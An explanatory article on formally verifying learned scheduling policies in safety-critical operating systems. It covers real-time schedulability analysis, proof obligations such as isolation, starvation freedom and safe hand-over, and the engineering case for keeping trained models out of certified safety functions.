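# Formal verification of learned policy components in safety-critical operating systems

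## Background on safety-critical scheduling and learned policies

An operating system shares a computer's processors, memory and devices among the programs that run on it. It makes hundreds of kinds of decisions, such as which program runs next and which data stay in memory, using rules that programmers have traditionally written by hand. A learned policy is a decision rule, inside or beside the operating system, produced by training or automated search instead. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software has a stated property.

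In safety-critical systems, such as the computers that fly aircraft, apply brakes or stop industrial presses, a late or wrong action can kill. Engineers already prove some properties of conventional operating systems for such uses. It is much less clear what they could prove if a trained model made some of the decisions.

### Kernels, schedulers and deadlines

The kernel is the part of the operating system that has full control of the hardware. It runs whenever a program requests a service or a device sends an interrupt, and a hardware timer interrupts at intervals so that no program can keep the processor indefinitely. At these moments the scheduler, a component of the kernel, chooses which waiting task each processor core will run.

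A scheduling policy determines which task runs next. The mechanism that carries out this choice is the context switch, in which the kernel saves the state of the outgoing task and loads the state of the incoming one. Per Brinch Hansen introduced the separation of policy and mechanism in the RC 4000 system around 1969, and it lets engineers change the policy without touching the code that executes it. However, a proof about the mechanism does not cover the policy, so a kernel that performs context switches correctly can still switch to the wrong task.

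*Scheduling*, a set of university lecture notes by Pâris, lists the aims of general-purpose schedulers as quick response, high throughput, fairness and avoiding starvation (where a ready task never gets a core). Linux is the usual example. From 2007, its default policy ran whichever task had received the least weighted processor time. Version 6.6 replaced that policy in 2023 with one called EEVDF, which favours the task with the earliest "virtual deadline". Despite the name, the kernel computes a virtual deadline from a task's weight and time slice, not from a physical time limit such as when a brake must engage.

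Safety-critical systems have real deadlines. A hard task is one whose missed deadline counts as a system failure, as with the code that fires an airbag. A soft task, such as drawing a map on a screen, may be late at a cost in quality only. To show that hard tasks will be on time, engineers need the worst-case execution time (WCET) of each one, an upper bound on how long its code can run on the given hardware. If a brake controller runs every 10 milliseconds and never needs more than 2, it takes at most a fifth of one core. Write C for a task's WCET and T for its period. For independent tasks on a single core, each due before its next run begins, a scheduler that always runs the task with the earliest deadline meets every deadline exactly when

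C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ 1

provided that the scheduler can interrupt a running task and that switching costs nothing. Liu and Layland proved this in 1973. Engineers call the property schedulability, and the proof belongs to one policy. Put a trained rule in its place and the sum can stay well under 1 while a task misses its deadline, because the rule ran something else first.

Budgets and partitions also limit the damage one component can do to another. A budget is the processor time a component may use in each period, and the kernel stops the component when it has used that time. A partition is a group of tasks with its own region of memory and share of processor time, so a fault in the cabin entertainment software cannot corrupt or delay flight controls in another partition.

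Safety standards assign a component an assurance level based on the harm its failure could do, and this level determines how much evidence the component needs. Civil aviation uses Development Assurance Levels (DAL) from E to A, with A the strictest. Road vehicles use Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Industrial equipment uses Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

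### Kinds of learned policy and where they run

The simplest learned policies are small models that each make one narrow decision. LinnOS, a research system from 2020, uses a neural network in the kernel to predict whether a request to a solid-state drive will be fast or slow. Saxena, Chen and colleagues write in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* that the inputs are the delays of recent requests and the number still pending, and that the kernel can revoke a request if the network predicts it will be slow. A decision tree can do a similar job with a series of threshold comparisons. Its depth limits the number of comparisons per decision, which makes its running time easier to bound and its logic easier to read.

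A reinforcement-learned controller is trained by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward such as throughput, and adjusts its behaviour. The controller is often a neural network. *Towards Agentic OS* (2025) criticises earlier schedulers of this type because they often only adjust settings within a range that engineers fixed beforehand. A safety engineer might see that restriction as an advantage, since a proof can start from a fixed set of permitted outputs.

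The newest kind of learned policy is an ordinary program written by a language model. *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2026) generates complete Linux schedulers this way. In *Polymorph* (Sysman, Liargkovas et al., 2026), a language model writes a policy once, and a conventional tuning program adjusts its parameters while the machine runs.

A learned policy can run in one of three places. Code compiled into the kernel is fast, but an error there can crash the whole machine. A model in a user process is slower to reach, and the kernel can ignore its advice. Viacheslav Dubeyko, an engineer at IBM, has proposed this arrangement for Linux, with all training and inference outside the kernel. Borisov reported in *New Proposal Explores Machine Learning Assistance for Linux Kernel Behavior* that the patches were experimental and had not been merged into the mainline kernel. Keeping the model out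 of the kernel matters most when the model is large. In *An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) put a language model in a separate component and cached its plans, because the model takes tens of seconds or more to respond and a system call usually takes microseconds to milliseconds.

The third place is a loadable extension. The main example is sched_ext, which entered Linux in version 6.12. It lets an administrator load a scheduling policy into a running kernel as a set of eBPF programs, which are small programs that the kernel accepts only after an automatic check. The kernel then calls the policy when a task wakes and needs a core, when a task joins a queue, and when a core runs out of work.

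According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* page, sched_ext takes over normal, batch and idle tasks by default. The list does not include Linux's real-time classes. The kernel unloads the policy and returns every task to the default scheduler after an internal error, after a ready task stalls, or when an operator presses a key sequence. The documentation guarantees system integrity whatever the loaded policy does, but this covers only keeping the machine running. A task that is late but has not stalled does not trigger the return, and the default scheduler gives no deadline guarantee either.

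### Why researchers want learned policies

The fullest case for learned policies comes from the Learning-Directed Operating System (LDOS) project, a collaboration between four American universities, funded by the National Science Foundation. In *LDOS*, an article for the Association for Computing Machinery's operating-systems group (SIGOPS), the team argues that present policies are rigid and contain assumptions about workloads and hardware that were reasonable when written but no longer hold. Linux still uses a processor-scheduling algorithm from 1995, and earlier research found the kernel leaving cores idle while tasks were waiting. Each subsystem also makes decisions separately, using only its own counters. Operators compensate by buying more hardware than they need, which the team says pushes utilisation in public clouds as low as 10%.

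Measurements by Sysman and colleagues support the claim that no fixed rule suits every workload. They ran a database alongside batch jobs and recorded its 99th-percentile latency, the delay that 99 requests in 100 stay under. This latency was 18 milliseconds under the Linux default. A policy that gave every task a 20-millisecond turn raised it to 4.4 seconds, while a policy that let newly woken tasks jump the queue cut it to 4.3 milliseconds. But on a processor-bound workload, the 20-millisecond policy nearly doubled batch throughput over the default, while the queue-jumping policy reduced it by 41%.

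The LDOS team's example closest to safety, from its SIGOPS article, is a robot that navigates well until a second application starts, then misses its navigation controller's scheduling deadlines and fails "catastrophically". *ConfigBot* (Dwivedula, Modak et al., 2025) reports milder failures in the underlying experiment, which used Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot whose navigation software must send movement commands at least 35 times a second. With default Linux settings, it came close to that rate only with more than four processor cores. With fewer cores, or with an object-detection program also running, the rate fell by up to a factor of three, and Spot stumbled, paused and could not settle at its destination. A different robot, the wheeled Jackal, hit obstacles when resources were short. The SIGOPS article describes the hardware as ample, but *ConfigBot* describes deployments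 of one to four cores as resource-constrained.

Hand-tuning does not reliably solve the problem either. In *On-Device CPU Scheduling for Sense-React Systems* (2022), a robot using settings chosen by the developer of its navigation software collided with an obstacle in more than half of the runs on one map.

Still, the robot example is better evidence against the Linux defaults than for a trained model in the kernel. Dwivedula and colleagues fixed the problem with an automated search over processor limits and message rates, after which navigation met its specification on a quarter of the cores. They also note that starving the object detector would have restored the command rate. A real-time engineer would have reserved processor time for navigation from the start. The LDOS team replies that such reservations take tedious work and fail when third-party applications make unpredictable demands.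 That objection is fair for a household robot with an app store, but weaker for a flight computer, whose software is known in advance.

The speed of adaptation matters too. Sysman and colleagues' tuner responds to a workload change within 2.5 seconds, which is quick for a server, but a robot sending 35 commands a second would send almost 90 in that time.

The advocates acknowledge that learned policies need large amounts of training data and can take more time to run than they save. In the SIGOPS article, they also concede that a wrong decision deep in the operating system can be catastrophic and hard to detect. Saxena and colleagues, from the same project, collected the objections on a slide titled "Keep Your Damn Models Out of My Kernel!" and answered them with guardrails, run-time checks that can switch a model off.

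### Three kinds of formal verification

In theorem proving, an engineer states in formal logic what the software should do and then proves that it does so. A program called a proof assistant checks every step. Because the proof can use induction, it can cover any number of tasks and unlimited running time. The best-known operating system result is the proof of seL4, a small kernel. In 2009, after years of expert work, its developers proved that its C code does only what its abstract specification allows, a relation known as refinement.

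Model checking replaces most of that labour with exhaustive search. The engineer describes the system as a set of states and the steps between them, and a tool explores every state the system can reach. If a property fails, the tool returns the exact sequence of steps that led to the failure, so the method can find bugs as well as rule them out. The number of states limits the method. Ten tasks with four possible states each give 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, and modelling a clock adds more.

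Abstract interpretation analyses a program by computing with ranges instead of single values. If a time slice lies between 1 and 20 milliseconds and the code doubles it, the result lies between 2 and 40, so one calculation covers every case. The computed ranges may include values that can never occur, so the method can raise false alarms, but a sound analysis never misses a real violation of the property it checks. The automatic check on eBPF programs works this way. It establishes that a sched_ext policy stays within its permitted memory and that each call to it ends, but not that every task eventually runs, so the kernel also has to watch for stalls. Researchers apply the same method to neural networks by passing a range of inputs through the layers at once.

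### What is in use today

Learned scheduling is already in production, mostly in data centres. Since early 2024, Google's Borg system, which assigns work to machines across its data centres, has used a model that predicts how long each virtual machine will run. Worah and Maas (2025), in *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, reported that the share of empty machines, which Google needs for maintenance and large jobs, rose by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points. Google compiled the model into the scheduler because a separate prediction server would have run on the system it was helping to schedule. The model's median response time is 9 microseconds, which is a sensible measure for a data centre, but a hard real-time task would require the maximum response time.

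Borg also runs a scheduling rule that language models found by automated search. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* announcement (2025) reported a gain of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide and listed the code's readability as one of the rule's advantages. Both Google systems choose a machine for each job, but the kernel on that machine still decides which task runs next.

Consumer processors use machine learning closer to that decision. Intel (2026) describes Thread Director, a feature of its Core chips, as hardware that uses machine learning to help the operating system match tasks to fast or efficient cores. *Scheduled Disclosure* (2025) reverse-engineered Thread Director and found that it sorts each running thread into one of four classes by the instructions it executes. Its output is a hint, and the operating system makes the final choice of core.

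Meta (2026) runs a sched_ext policy on the servers that select its advertisements, and reported a 28% cut in 99th-percentile latency at one stage when it replaced an older kernel and scheduler. Engineers wrote that policy from their own knowledge of which threads matter, although large-scale use of sched_ext policies is sometimes mistaken for use of learned ones. The deployment is good evidence that a company can swap scheduling policies safely in a data centre, but it provides no evidence about learned policies.

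No learned scheduler is publicly known to run in a certified safety function, at any DAL, ASIL or SIL. Suppliers of certified safety systems publish little about their internals, so an unannounced case is possible. Known deployments of learned schedulers are in settings where a poor decision wastes capacity or slows a program.

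## What a proof about a learned policy would have to establish

A learned scheduling policy takes in what the kernel can observe, such as which tasks are waiting and for how long, and returns an action, such as the task to run next. A proof can treat it as a function π from observations to actions. *Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty et al., 2020) similarly defines a scheduler as a function that assigns a task to every tick of the processor's clock. The definition fits neural networks, decision trees and hand-written rules, so the obligations below apply to conventional policies too. But an engineer can usually read the code of a hand-written rule and see why it meets them.

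If the module stores earlier decisions or keeps training while in use, its memory and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are part of the system's state, so the proof has to cover every value they could take. The proof is much easier for a bounded module, whose interface, set of permitted outputs, and limits on time and memory are all fixed.

### Invariants

Let s be the complete state of the system, including the clock, the queues and the work each task still has to do. Let P(s) be the set of actions the module may take in that state. The next state also depends on events outside the module's control, such as new arrivals, interrupts and jobs that run longer than usual. Let w be these events, and let step(s, a, w) be the state that follows action a.

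An invariant is a set I of states that contains the starting state and meets this condition:

for every s in I, every a in P(s) and every w, step(s, a, w) is in I

By induction, the system then never leaves I. If every state in I is safe, the system stays safe whichever permitted actions the module picks. P(s) must also contain at least one action for every s in I, because otherwise the condition would hold trivially in a state where the module has no permitted action.

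The invariant I has to require that enough time remains to finish every hard task by its deadline. Requiring only that no hard task has missed a deadline yet is too weak. If a task has 2 milliseconds of work left and its deadline is 1 millisecond away, it has not yet missed the deadline, but it will, whatever the scheduler does. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues find states that meet the stronger requirement by treating scheduling as a game. The scheduler picks the task to run, and an opponent picks when jobs arrive and how long they take. A state is safe if the scheduler can meet every hard deadline from there, however the opponent plays.

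### Obligations on the module itself

The most basic obligation is memory safety and termination:

for every observation o, the code that computes π(o) touches only its own memory and returns after finitely many steps

A proof would have to show that the policy module writes only to memory it is allowed to change and always finishes running. Otherwise, the module could overwrite kernel data or hang the processor. Both properties are usually easy to prove for a neural network because inference, the calculation of an output from an input, is a fixed series of multiplications and additions, and the number of passes through each loop depends on the size of the layers, not on the weights. For less regular code, engineers look for a whole number that decreases on every pass through a loop but never falls below zero, which limits the number of passes. *CrossCheck I* (Dall'Olio, 2026) extends this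 argument to bounds on the computing resources used by whole programs, with every proof checked in the Lean proof assistant.

A kernel can also require a program to come with a proof before loading it. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker that runs inside the kernel and examines BPF programs that carry their own proofs. The checker needs limits too, since a malicious proof could otherwise make it run forever. Its memory limit is 33 bytes per byte of proof, plus about a megabyte.

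The module's outputs must also stay within the permitted set. If obs(s) is the part of the state that the module can see, then:

for every s in I, π(obs(s)) is in P(s)

A proof about a learned scheduler would have to show that it never chooses a task that has exited, is waiting for a disk or is already running. *Asterinas* (2025), which describes an operating system written in the memory-safe language Rust, gives an example. A scheduling policy written entirely in safe code could still break the kernel's memory safety by putting the same task on two processors at once. The proof therefore has to cover the policy's choices as well as the memory its own code touches.

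Engineers can enforce this obligation with a filter, a short piece of conventional code that passes permitted actions through and replaces all others with a default. The filter has to check the state when the action is applied, because a task that was ready when inference began may have blocked by the time inference ends.

Training with penalties is a poor substitute for a filter. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues trained a scheduler with deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a neural network, and penalized it for each missed hard deadline. It still missed hard deadlines after long training with very high penalties. They tested one method on one family of problems, but the limitation is general because a penalty makes an outcome rarer without ruling it out.

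The third obligation concerns resources. With C as the time limit and K as the stack limit:

for every observation o, time(π, o) ≤ C and stack(π, o) ≤ K

The stack is the memory that holds the data of functions still in progress, and kernel stacks are small. For successive calls, the analysis adds up their running times but takes the maximum of their stack use, because only peak use matters for the stack. *CrossCheck II* (2026) describes a compiler plugin that enforces rules of this kind. It rejects a function marked as real-time if the function allocates memory, throws an exception, calls through a pointer, or contains a loop or recursion that the plugin cannot bound.

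Whether a bound on the module's execution time still holds after retraining depends on the kind of model. A network with fixed layer sizes does the same number of operations after retraining, so the old bound on operations still applies. Retraining can make a decision tree deeper unless engineers cap its depth, and a program written by a language model needs a new analysis for each new version. Alternatively, the operating system can enforce a time budget and take a default action when the module's time runs out. This protects the other tasks even if the estimate of C, the module's worst-case execution time, was wrong.

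### Isolation

Spatial isolation means that a step by one component leaves the memory of every other component unchanged, except in areas they have agreed to share. For components i and j that share nothing:

memory of j after a step by i = memory of j before it

*Compositional Virtual Timelines* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two definitions of temporal isolation. Under the weaker one, each partition receives its full budget in every period, whatever the other partitions do. Under the stronger one, the tasks inside a partition also run in the same order as they would if the partition had the machine to itself. The stronger definition matters for security, because a malicious program could otherwise learn secrets from the timing of its own turns. It can also matter for safety, if cooperating tasks rely on running in a certain order.

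*Virtual Timeline* (Liu, Rieg and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, defines the stronger property over every placement of a partition's time slots that respects its budget and period. It finds that the property holds when each task's period is a multiple of the partition's period. A learned policy could in principle choose the slots under those conditions without changing the order of tasks inside any partition. However, the group's verified schedulers use conventional rules, so nobody has tested this idea in them.

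### Schedulability and response-time analysis

For hard tasks the central obligation is schedulability:

for every hard task and every job it releases, finishing time − release time ≤ deadline

A scheduler can always run the highest-priority ready task and still miss deadlines, because the priorities may be wrong or there may be too much work. Liu, Rieg and colleagues point out that many earlier kernel proofs showed only that the scheduler follows its priorities, which is simpler to prove than that tasks meet their deadlines.

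Response-time analysis calculates the latest time at which a task can finish under fixed priorities. Take a task that needs C milliseconds. In a window of length R, a higher-priority task with period T₁ can arrive at most R/T₁ times, rounded up, and each arrival takes up to C₁. Writing ⌈ ⌉ for rounding up, the worst-case response time is the smallest R that satisfies

R = C + ⌈R/T₁⌉·C₁ + ⌈R/T₂⌉·C₂ + …

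where the sum covers every task of higher priority. R appears on both sides, so the analyst starts with R = C, calculates the right-hand side, puts the answer back in and repeats until the number stops changing.

Dall'Olio gives a short proof that the bound is sound. Suppose the task has not finished by time R. Then the processor has never been idle, since this task was always waiting to use it. The task has received less than C, and the higher-priority tasks have received at most the rest of the right-hand side. Together they have used less than R milliseconds, but the processor was busy for all R, a contradiction. The proof assumes that no higher-priority work is left over at the start, that arrivals keep their minimum spacing, that the execution times are true upper bounds, and that switching between tasks takes no time or is already counted.

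Other published analyses have been less reliable. *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites numerous recent reports of errors in pen-and-paper schedulability proofs. One remedy is Prosa, a library of scheduling definitions and proofs for the proof assistant Rocq. It includes *RTA for Fully Preemptive FP Scheduling with Computed Fixpoints*, a machine-checked analysis of fixed-priority scheduling in which a more urgent task can interrupt at any time. In January 2026 the Prosa project released pyRTA, a Python library that implements the verified analyses. *ProsaBuddy* reports that proving the lemmas of one scheduling paper can take several weeks, but its language-model agents have proved lemmas that need hundreds of steps in Rocq, so the effort required is probably falling.

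### A worked example with three tasks

Suppose one core runs three tasks, and each job must finish before the next job of the same task begins. Inference for the learned policy has the highest priority, then hard task A, then hard task B. Soft tasks use the remaining time.

| Task | Time needed (ms) | Period and deadline (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1 | 10 |
| A | 2 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 20 |

A waits only for inference, so it finishes by 2 + 1 = 3 ms. B takes 8 ms to run, and one arrival each of inference and A raises the total to 8 + 1 + 2 = 11 ms. Both arrive a second time within those 11 ms, which raises the total to 8 + 2 + 4 = 14 ms. Neither arrives again within 14 ms, so B finishes by then, before its deadline of 20 ms.

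In the first 20 ms, inference runs from 0 to 1 ms, A from 1 to 3 ms and B from 3 to 10 ms. Inference and A then run again until 13 ms, and B finishes at 14 ms. The last 6 ms, or 30% of the processor's time, are free for soft tasks.

Now suppose the policy also ranks the hard tasks and puts B above A. Inference runs until 1 ms and B runs until 9 ms. A then runs for 1 ms before the next inference interrupts it at 10 ms, so A finishes at 12 ms and misses its deadline at 10 ms. The total load is still 70%, no task takes longer than expected, and the module uses only its allotted 1 ms, so the policy's ordering alone causes the failure.

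Task A can also miss its deadline even when the priorities are in the right order. If inference has no time budget and one run takes 9 ms, A has 1 ms left before its deadline but needs 2 ms. A filter on the module's outputs would not help, because the delay occurs before the module produces an output. The safety case therefore needs both a time budget for inference and a restriction on outputs.

The same formula gives the largest possible inference budget. A's deadline alone would allow 8 ms of inference in every 10 ms, but B's allows only 4 ms. At that limit, B finishes exactly at 20 ms and the soft tasks get no processor time.

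Adding an inference task can also make other tasks miss deadlines they used to meet. *Compositional Virtual Timelines* gives an example with two partitions, one needing 10 ms in every 30 ms and the other 10 ms in every 40 ms. Adding a third that needs 20 ms in every 50 ms raises the load from 58% to 98%. Under fixed priorities, the third partition misses its deadline at 50 ms, while under an earliest-deadline-first rule all three meet their deadlines. An engineer who adds inference to a fixed-priority system has to repeat the analysis for every lower-priority task.

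### Obligations over longer periods

Starvation freedom with a stated bound L requires that:

if a task is ready at time t and stays ready, it runs at some time no later than t + L

The bound matters because a task guaranteed only to run eventually could wait a year. Saxena and colleagues give 100 ms as an example in a list of properties for run-time guardrails. In the three-task system, soft tasks get 6 ms in every 20. If they take turns of 2 ms each, up to 15 soft tasks can each start within 100 ms, but a sixteenth could wait longer. A learned policy that doesn't run tasks in strict rotation needs another rule to keep the bound, such as one that moves a task to the front when it has waited long enough.

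Work conservation prevents wasted capacity. Prosa's *Definition of Work Conservation* covers a single processor:

if a job is ready but not running at time t, some other job is running at time t

The definition ignores priority, so a scheduler that ran a soft task while A was waiting would satisfy it. With several cores, the usual requirement is that no core stays idle while another has tasks waiting, and researchers have proved a version of this for some hand-written schedulers. Linux has repeatedly failed to meet it. Goel, Mikek and colleagues used an automated solver to find a bug in the scheduler Linux used at the time (*Quantitative Verification of Scheduling Heuristics*, 2023). An unnecessary check made the load balancer stop early, which could leave cores idle while many tasks were ready to run.

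Some systems should not be work-conserving. If a partition's timing must be independent of other partitions, the partition has to stop when it has used up its budget, even if nothing else needs the core. An engineer has to decide which property each part of the system needs before trying to prove either.

Repeatable behaviour means that the same observation always leads to the same action:

if o₁ = o₂, then π(o₁) = π(o₂)

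A mathematical function always gives the same output for the same input, but the code that runs a learned policy may not. The module may sample its output at random or continue to learn. Parallel code may add floating-point numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. These differences can cause faults that nobody can reproduce. Saxena and colleagues warn that engineers may be unable to recreate the exact inputs behind a decision on a live system, so the module should record its observations along with its actions. A monitor that watches a single run cannot establish repeatability, because that requires comparing two runs.

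A policy can also do harm by changing its mind too often. Two cores might pass a task back and forth, and the task would lose time on each move because its data are no longer in the nearest cache. Zhang and colleagues list stability among the things that learning-based schedulers must control carefully. A simple form of the obligation is:

in any window of length W, the module changes its decision at most k times

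A minimum holding time h limits the policy to k = ⌈W/h⌉ changes of action in any window of length W, and engineers can then add k times the duration of a change to the response-time calculation. The rule must allow an earlier change when the current action is no longer permitted, for example because the chosen task has finished.

### Hand-over and refinement

A fallback is only useful if it takes over while the situation can still be saved. Let I_F be the set of states from which the fallback policy can meet every hard deadline. The obligation is:

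whenever the module is active, the state will still be in I_F when the fallback takes control, after any delay in detecting the problem and switching

In the example with B ranked above A, suppose a monitor restores the correct order at 9 ms. No deadline has passed, but A still needs 2 ms and has only 1 ms left. To save A, the monitor must act early enough for the fallback to be in control by 8 ms, so a monitor that waits for a missed deadline can't save the job that missed it.

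Research on learned controllers for physical systems uses the same idea. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the learned policy acts while the state is judged recoverable. Otherwise, a backup controller steers the system back to a verified invariant set. The proof depends on the backup controller and an analysis of uncertainty, and requires no assumptions about the learned network's structure.

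All of these statements concern a mathematical model of the software. Refinement connects them to the binary:

every behaviour of the binary is a behaviour that the specification allows

Read literally, this test could pass a program that hangs, because such a program never does anything forbidden. The proof in *Virtual Timeline* uses a stricter form of refinement that also preserves termination. It covers a scheduler of about 20 lines of C, from its specification to its assembly code. The proof models time in whole slots between timer interrupts and assumes that switching tasks takes negligible time. *RefinedProsa* (Bedarkar, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2025) avoids the slots by linking response-time analysis to the C code of schedulers that do not use interrupts. Neither result includes a learned component.

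For a neural network, refinement also has to cover the arithmetic. A team might verify a network using exact real numbers and then ship a version with weights rounded to 8 bits. The original proof does not apply to the rounded network, which can pick a different task near a boundary between two choices. Even if the binary is correct, the proof also needs accurate execution times, which depend on the hardware.

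### Two theorems about the same module

Safety engineers could aim for either of two quite different theorems. An *any-output theorem* holds whatever the module returns:

for every s in I, every a in P(s) and every w, step(s, a, w) is in I

This is the invariant condition from above, with a filter and a budget to enforce the limits. The learned function π does not appear in it, so the proof still holds if the network is retrained or corrupted.

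A *trained-model theorem* holds for one particular set of weights θ:

for every s in I and every w, step(s, π_θ(obs(s)), w) is in I

The any-output theorem implies the trained-model theorem for every model whose outputs stay in P(s), but the reverse does not hold. If the module in the worked example may rank the hard tasks, the any-output theorem is false, because ranking B above A is a counterexample. A particular network might still never rank B above A when doing so would make A late. To prove that, an engineer would have to show that the network scores A higher than B for every possible input in which A is at risk.

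Research on safe control often proves that a system stays safe whatever the learned policy outputs. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) restricts the learner to controller settings that all keep the system in the safe set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a layer after the network to map each action to a safe one, and the guarantee holds even if the network was trained without that layer. In *ShardNet* (2026), by contrast, a neural network represents the safe set, so that network must also be verified, and repaired if verification fails.

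These results come from physical systems with equations of motion. A kernel has different dynamics, so the proof method carries over better than the numbers do. Goel and colleagues model everything outside a scheduling rule as an environment that can behave in any way the real system could, and perhaps in some ways it could not. As with abstract interpretation, this can raise false alarms but cannot miss a real violation. An engineer could treat the learned module as part of that environment. A search that found no violation would then prove an any-output theorem, one that holds whatever the module outputs.

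Some guarantees are only probabilistic and weaken over time. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), each permitted action keeps the next state in the safe set with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is one in a million and the module decides every 10 ms, the guaranteed probability of staying in the safe set for an hour (360,000 decisions) is only about 70%. The true probability may be much higher, but a safety case can use only the guaranteed figure.

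The main objection to any-output theorems is that they rely on filters that block useful decisions. A better filter can block fewer of them. In the worked example, B can safely go before A as long as A starts by 8 ms, and B still finishes by 14 ms because soft tasks come last. A filter that calculates the remaining time could permit this order and step in at 8 ms. The module would have more freedom, and the theorem would still hold for any output. However, this filter is more complicated, and the engineers have to verify it and include its running time in the analysis.

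The table sets out what each theorem can contribute.

| Obligation | Any-output theorem | Trained-model theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety and termination | Yes, if the inference code is safe for all weights or runs behind memory protection with a budget | Needed for generated code that runs unprotected in the kernel |
| Permitted outputs | Yes, with a filter | Yes, by a proof over all inputs |
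| Time and stack | Yes, with enforced limits | Needed if nothing enforces the limits and the bound changes with training |
| Isolation | Yes; it depends on the kernel | Adds nothing if the kernel enforces it |
| Schedulability | Yes, if every permitted choice leaves enough time for hard tasks | Needed if the module may rank hard tasks freely |
| Starvation freedom | Yes, if long-waiting tasks move to the front | Possible, but the proof must cover long sequences of decisions |
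| Work conservation | Yes, if the filter forbids unnecessary idling | Needed if the module may leave a core idle |
| Repeatability | No; arbitrary outputs need not repeat | Yes, if the proof covers the code and its arithmetic |
| No harmful oscillation | Yes, with a minimum holding time | Needed without one |
| Safe hand-over | Yes, whatever the module did last | Not enough if a fault has changed the module |
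| Refinement | Must cover the kernel, filter and fallback | Must also cover the model's code and weights |

A theorem that holds for any output of the module cannot show that the module makes good decisions, because it would also hold for a module that chose at random from the permitted set. Evidence that the learned policy is worth having must come from tests or from a proof about the trained model.

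Engineers disagree about which theorem to seek when admitting learned policies. Some would keep learned policies out of safety functions entirely. If the model shares a machine with hard tasks, they still need an any-output theorem, but a very simple one showing that isolation keeps the model from affecting those tasks, whatever it does. Others would let an unproved policy influence more of the system within proved limits, which requires an any-output theorem with a larger permitted set.

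Researchers who verify neural networks want the trained-model theorem. It could justify decisions that no simple filter can approve, but they would have to prove it again after every retraining. In a fourth approach, engineers use learning only during development, to find a conventional program, and ship that program with a proof. The proof also applies to one particular product of training, but engineers can use established code verification tools, and the program does not change in service.

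## The case for keeping learned policies out of safety functions

Safety engineers who would keep trained models away from hard tasks could still let them manage soft tasks on the same machine. They object mainly because conventional schedulers are a good alternative. They can analyse a fixed timetable or a simple priority rule completely, and extra processor capacity usually costs less than persuading a certifier to accept a new kind of evidence. After an accident, investigators can also work out why a conventional scheduler ran each task when it did.

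### Simplicity, cost and traceability

If every job in the three-task example takes its full time, the schedule repeats every 20 ms, so an engineer can write it out on one page and check each deadline. A neural network has too many possible decisions to write out this way. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chipmaker's blog post, sums up the attitude as "Functional safety loves simplicity" and adds that IEC 61508, the main industrial safety standard, does not recommend AI above SIL 1.

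The designers of verified kernels also favour simple rules. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) describes LionsOS, an operating system for embedded devices that hard-codes each resource policy in a small module, which developers rewrite when the use changes. Heiser reasons that an embedded system's purpose determines its policy and does not suddenly change. Small modules also take much less effort to verify, because the effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size.

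A learned model also adds a new kind of failure to the safety case. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) treats many machine-learning models as statistical models, whose errors must count toward the dangerous-failure rate that the integrity level allows. At SIL 3, a function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Even if the whole allowance went to a module that decides every 10 ms, it could make only about 3 dangerous decisions in 10 trillion. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, a single machine would have to run for about 3,400 years without a dangerous failure.

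Engineers don't need this calculation for conventional software because the standards base its assessment on how it was designed and checked. That kind of assessment barely exists yet for AI. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, writes that under machinery standards AI is expected to meet the same requirements as other software, but that the methods and tools for doing so are "currently unclear". The first company to put a learned scheduler in a safety function would have to develop much of the safety argument itself, when it could simply buy a faster processor. This cost comparison is plausible but rests on engineering judgement, not published prices.

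Omron, which makes industrial robots, argues that AI control cannot belong to the safety-related part of a machine because that part must be deterministic. This is too strong, since a network with fixed weights and fixed arithmetic is deterministic. Omron's second argument is better: the data a model receives in operation may differ from its training data. A failure rate measured before deployment may then no longer apply.

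Pilots' associations are more concerned with what happens after a failure. In December 2025, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international pilots' federation IFALPA published a joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. It calls "black box" systems whose workings "cannot be understood or traced" unsuitable on board aircraft, in safety systems, in air traffic control and in maintenance. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* covers proposed European rules that would also bar AI systems from learning in service. In that article, the ECA said that labelling a system "AI" did not make a lower level of understanding acceptable.

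A learned scheduler could pass half of this test. With fixed weights and a log of its inputs, investigators could replay every decision, but they would see only a long series of multiplications that ranked one task above another. A shallow decision tree would do better. The associations wrote mainly about systems that advise pilots, and they ask that AI meet the same standards as other equipment. This requirement rules out an opaque network in a safety function, but not every trained model.

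### What the seL4 proofs cover

Supporters of exclusion can cite conventional kernels with very strong proofs. The seL4 kernel contains mechanisms for memory protection, communication and processor time, and leaves nearly all policy to programs outside it. According to Heiser, the original refinement proof covered about 8,500 lines of C and took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, not counting reusable tools. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and new research. Later proofs showed that seL4 can stop one application from altering or learning another's data without permission, and a separate tool checks that the compiled binary matches the C code.

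The proofs apply to a single core. They assume that the hardware behaves as documented and that the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code are correct. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but faults have turned up in the proofs' assumptions. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a critical bug that let a program with enough authority crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors. The bug also affected verified configurations, because the proof had assumed that cache-maintenance operations were correct.

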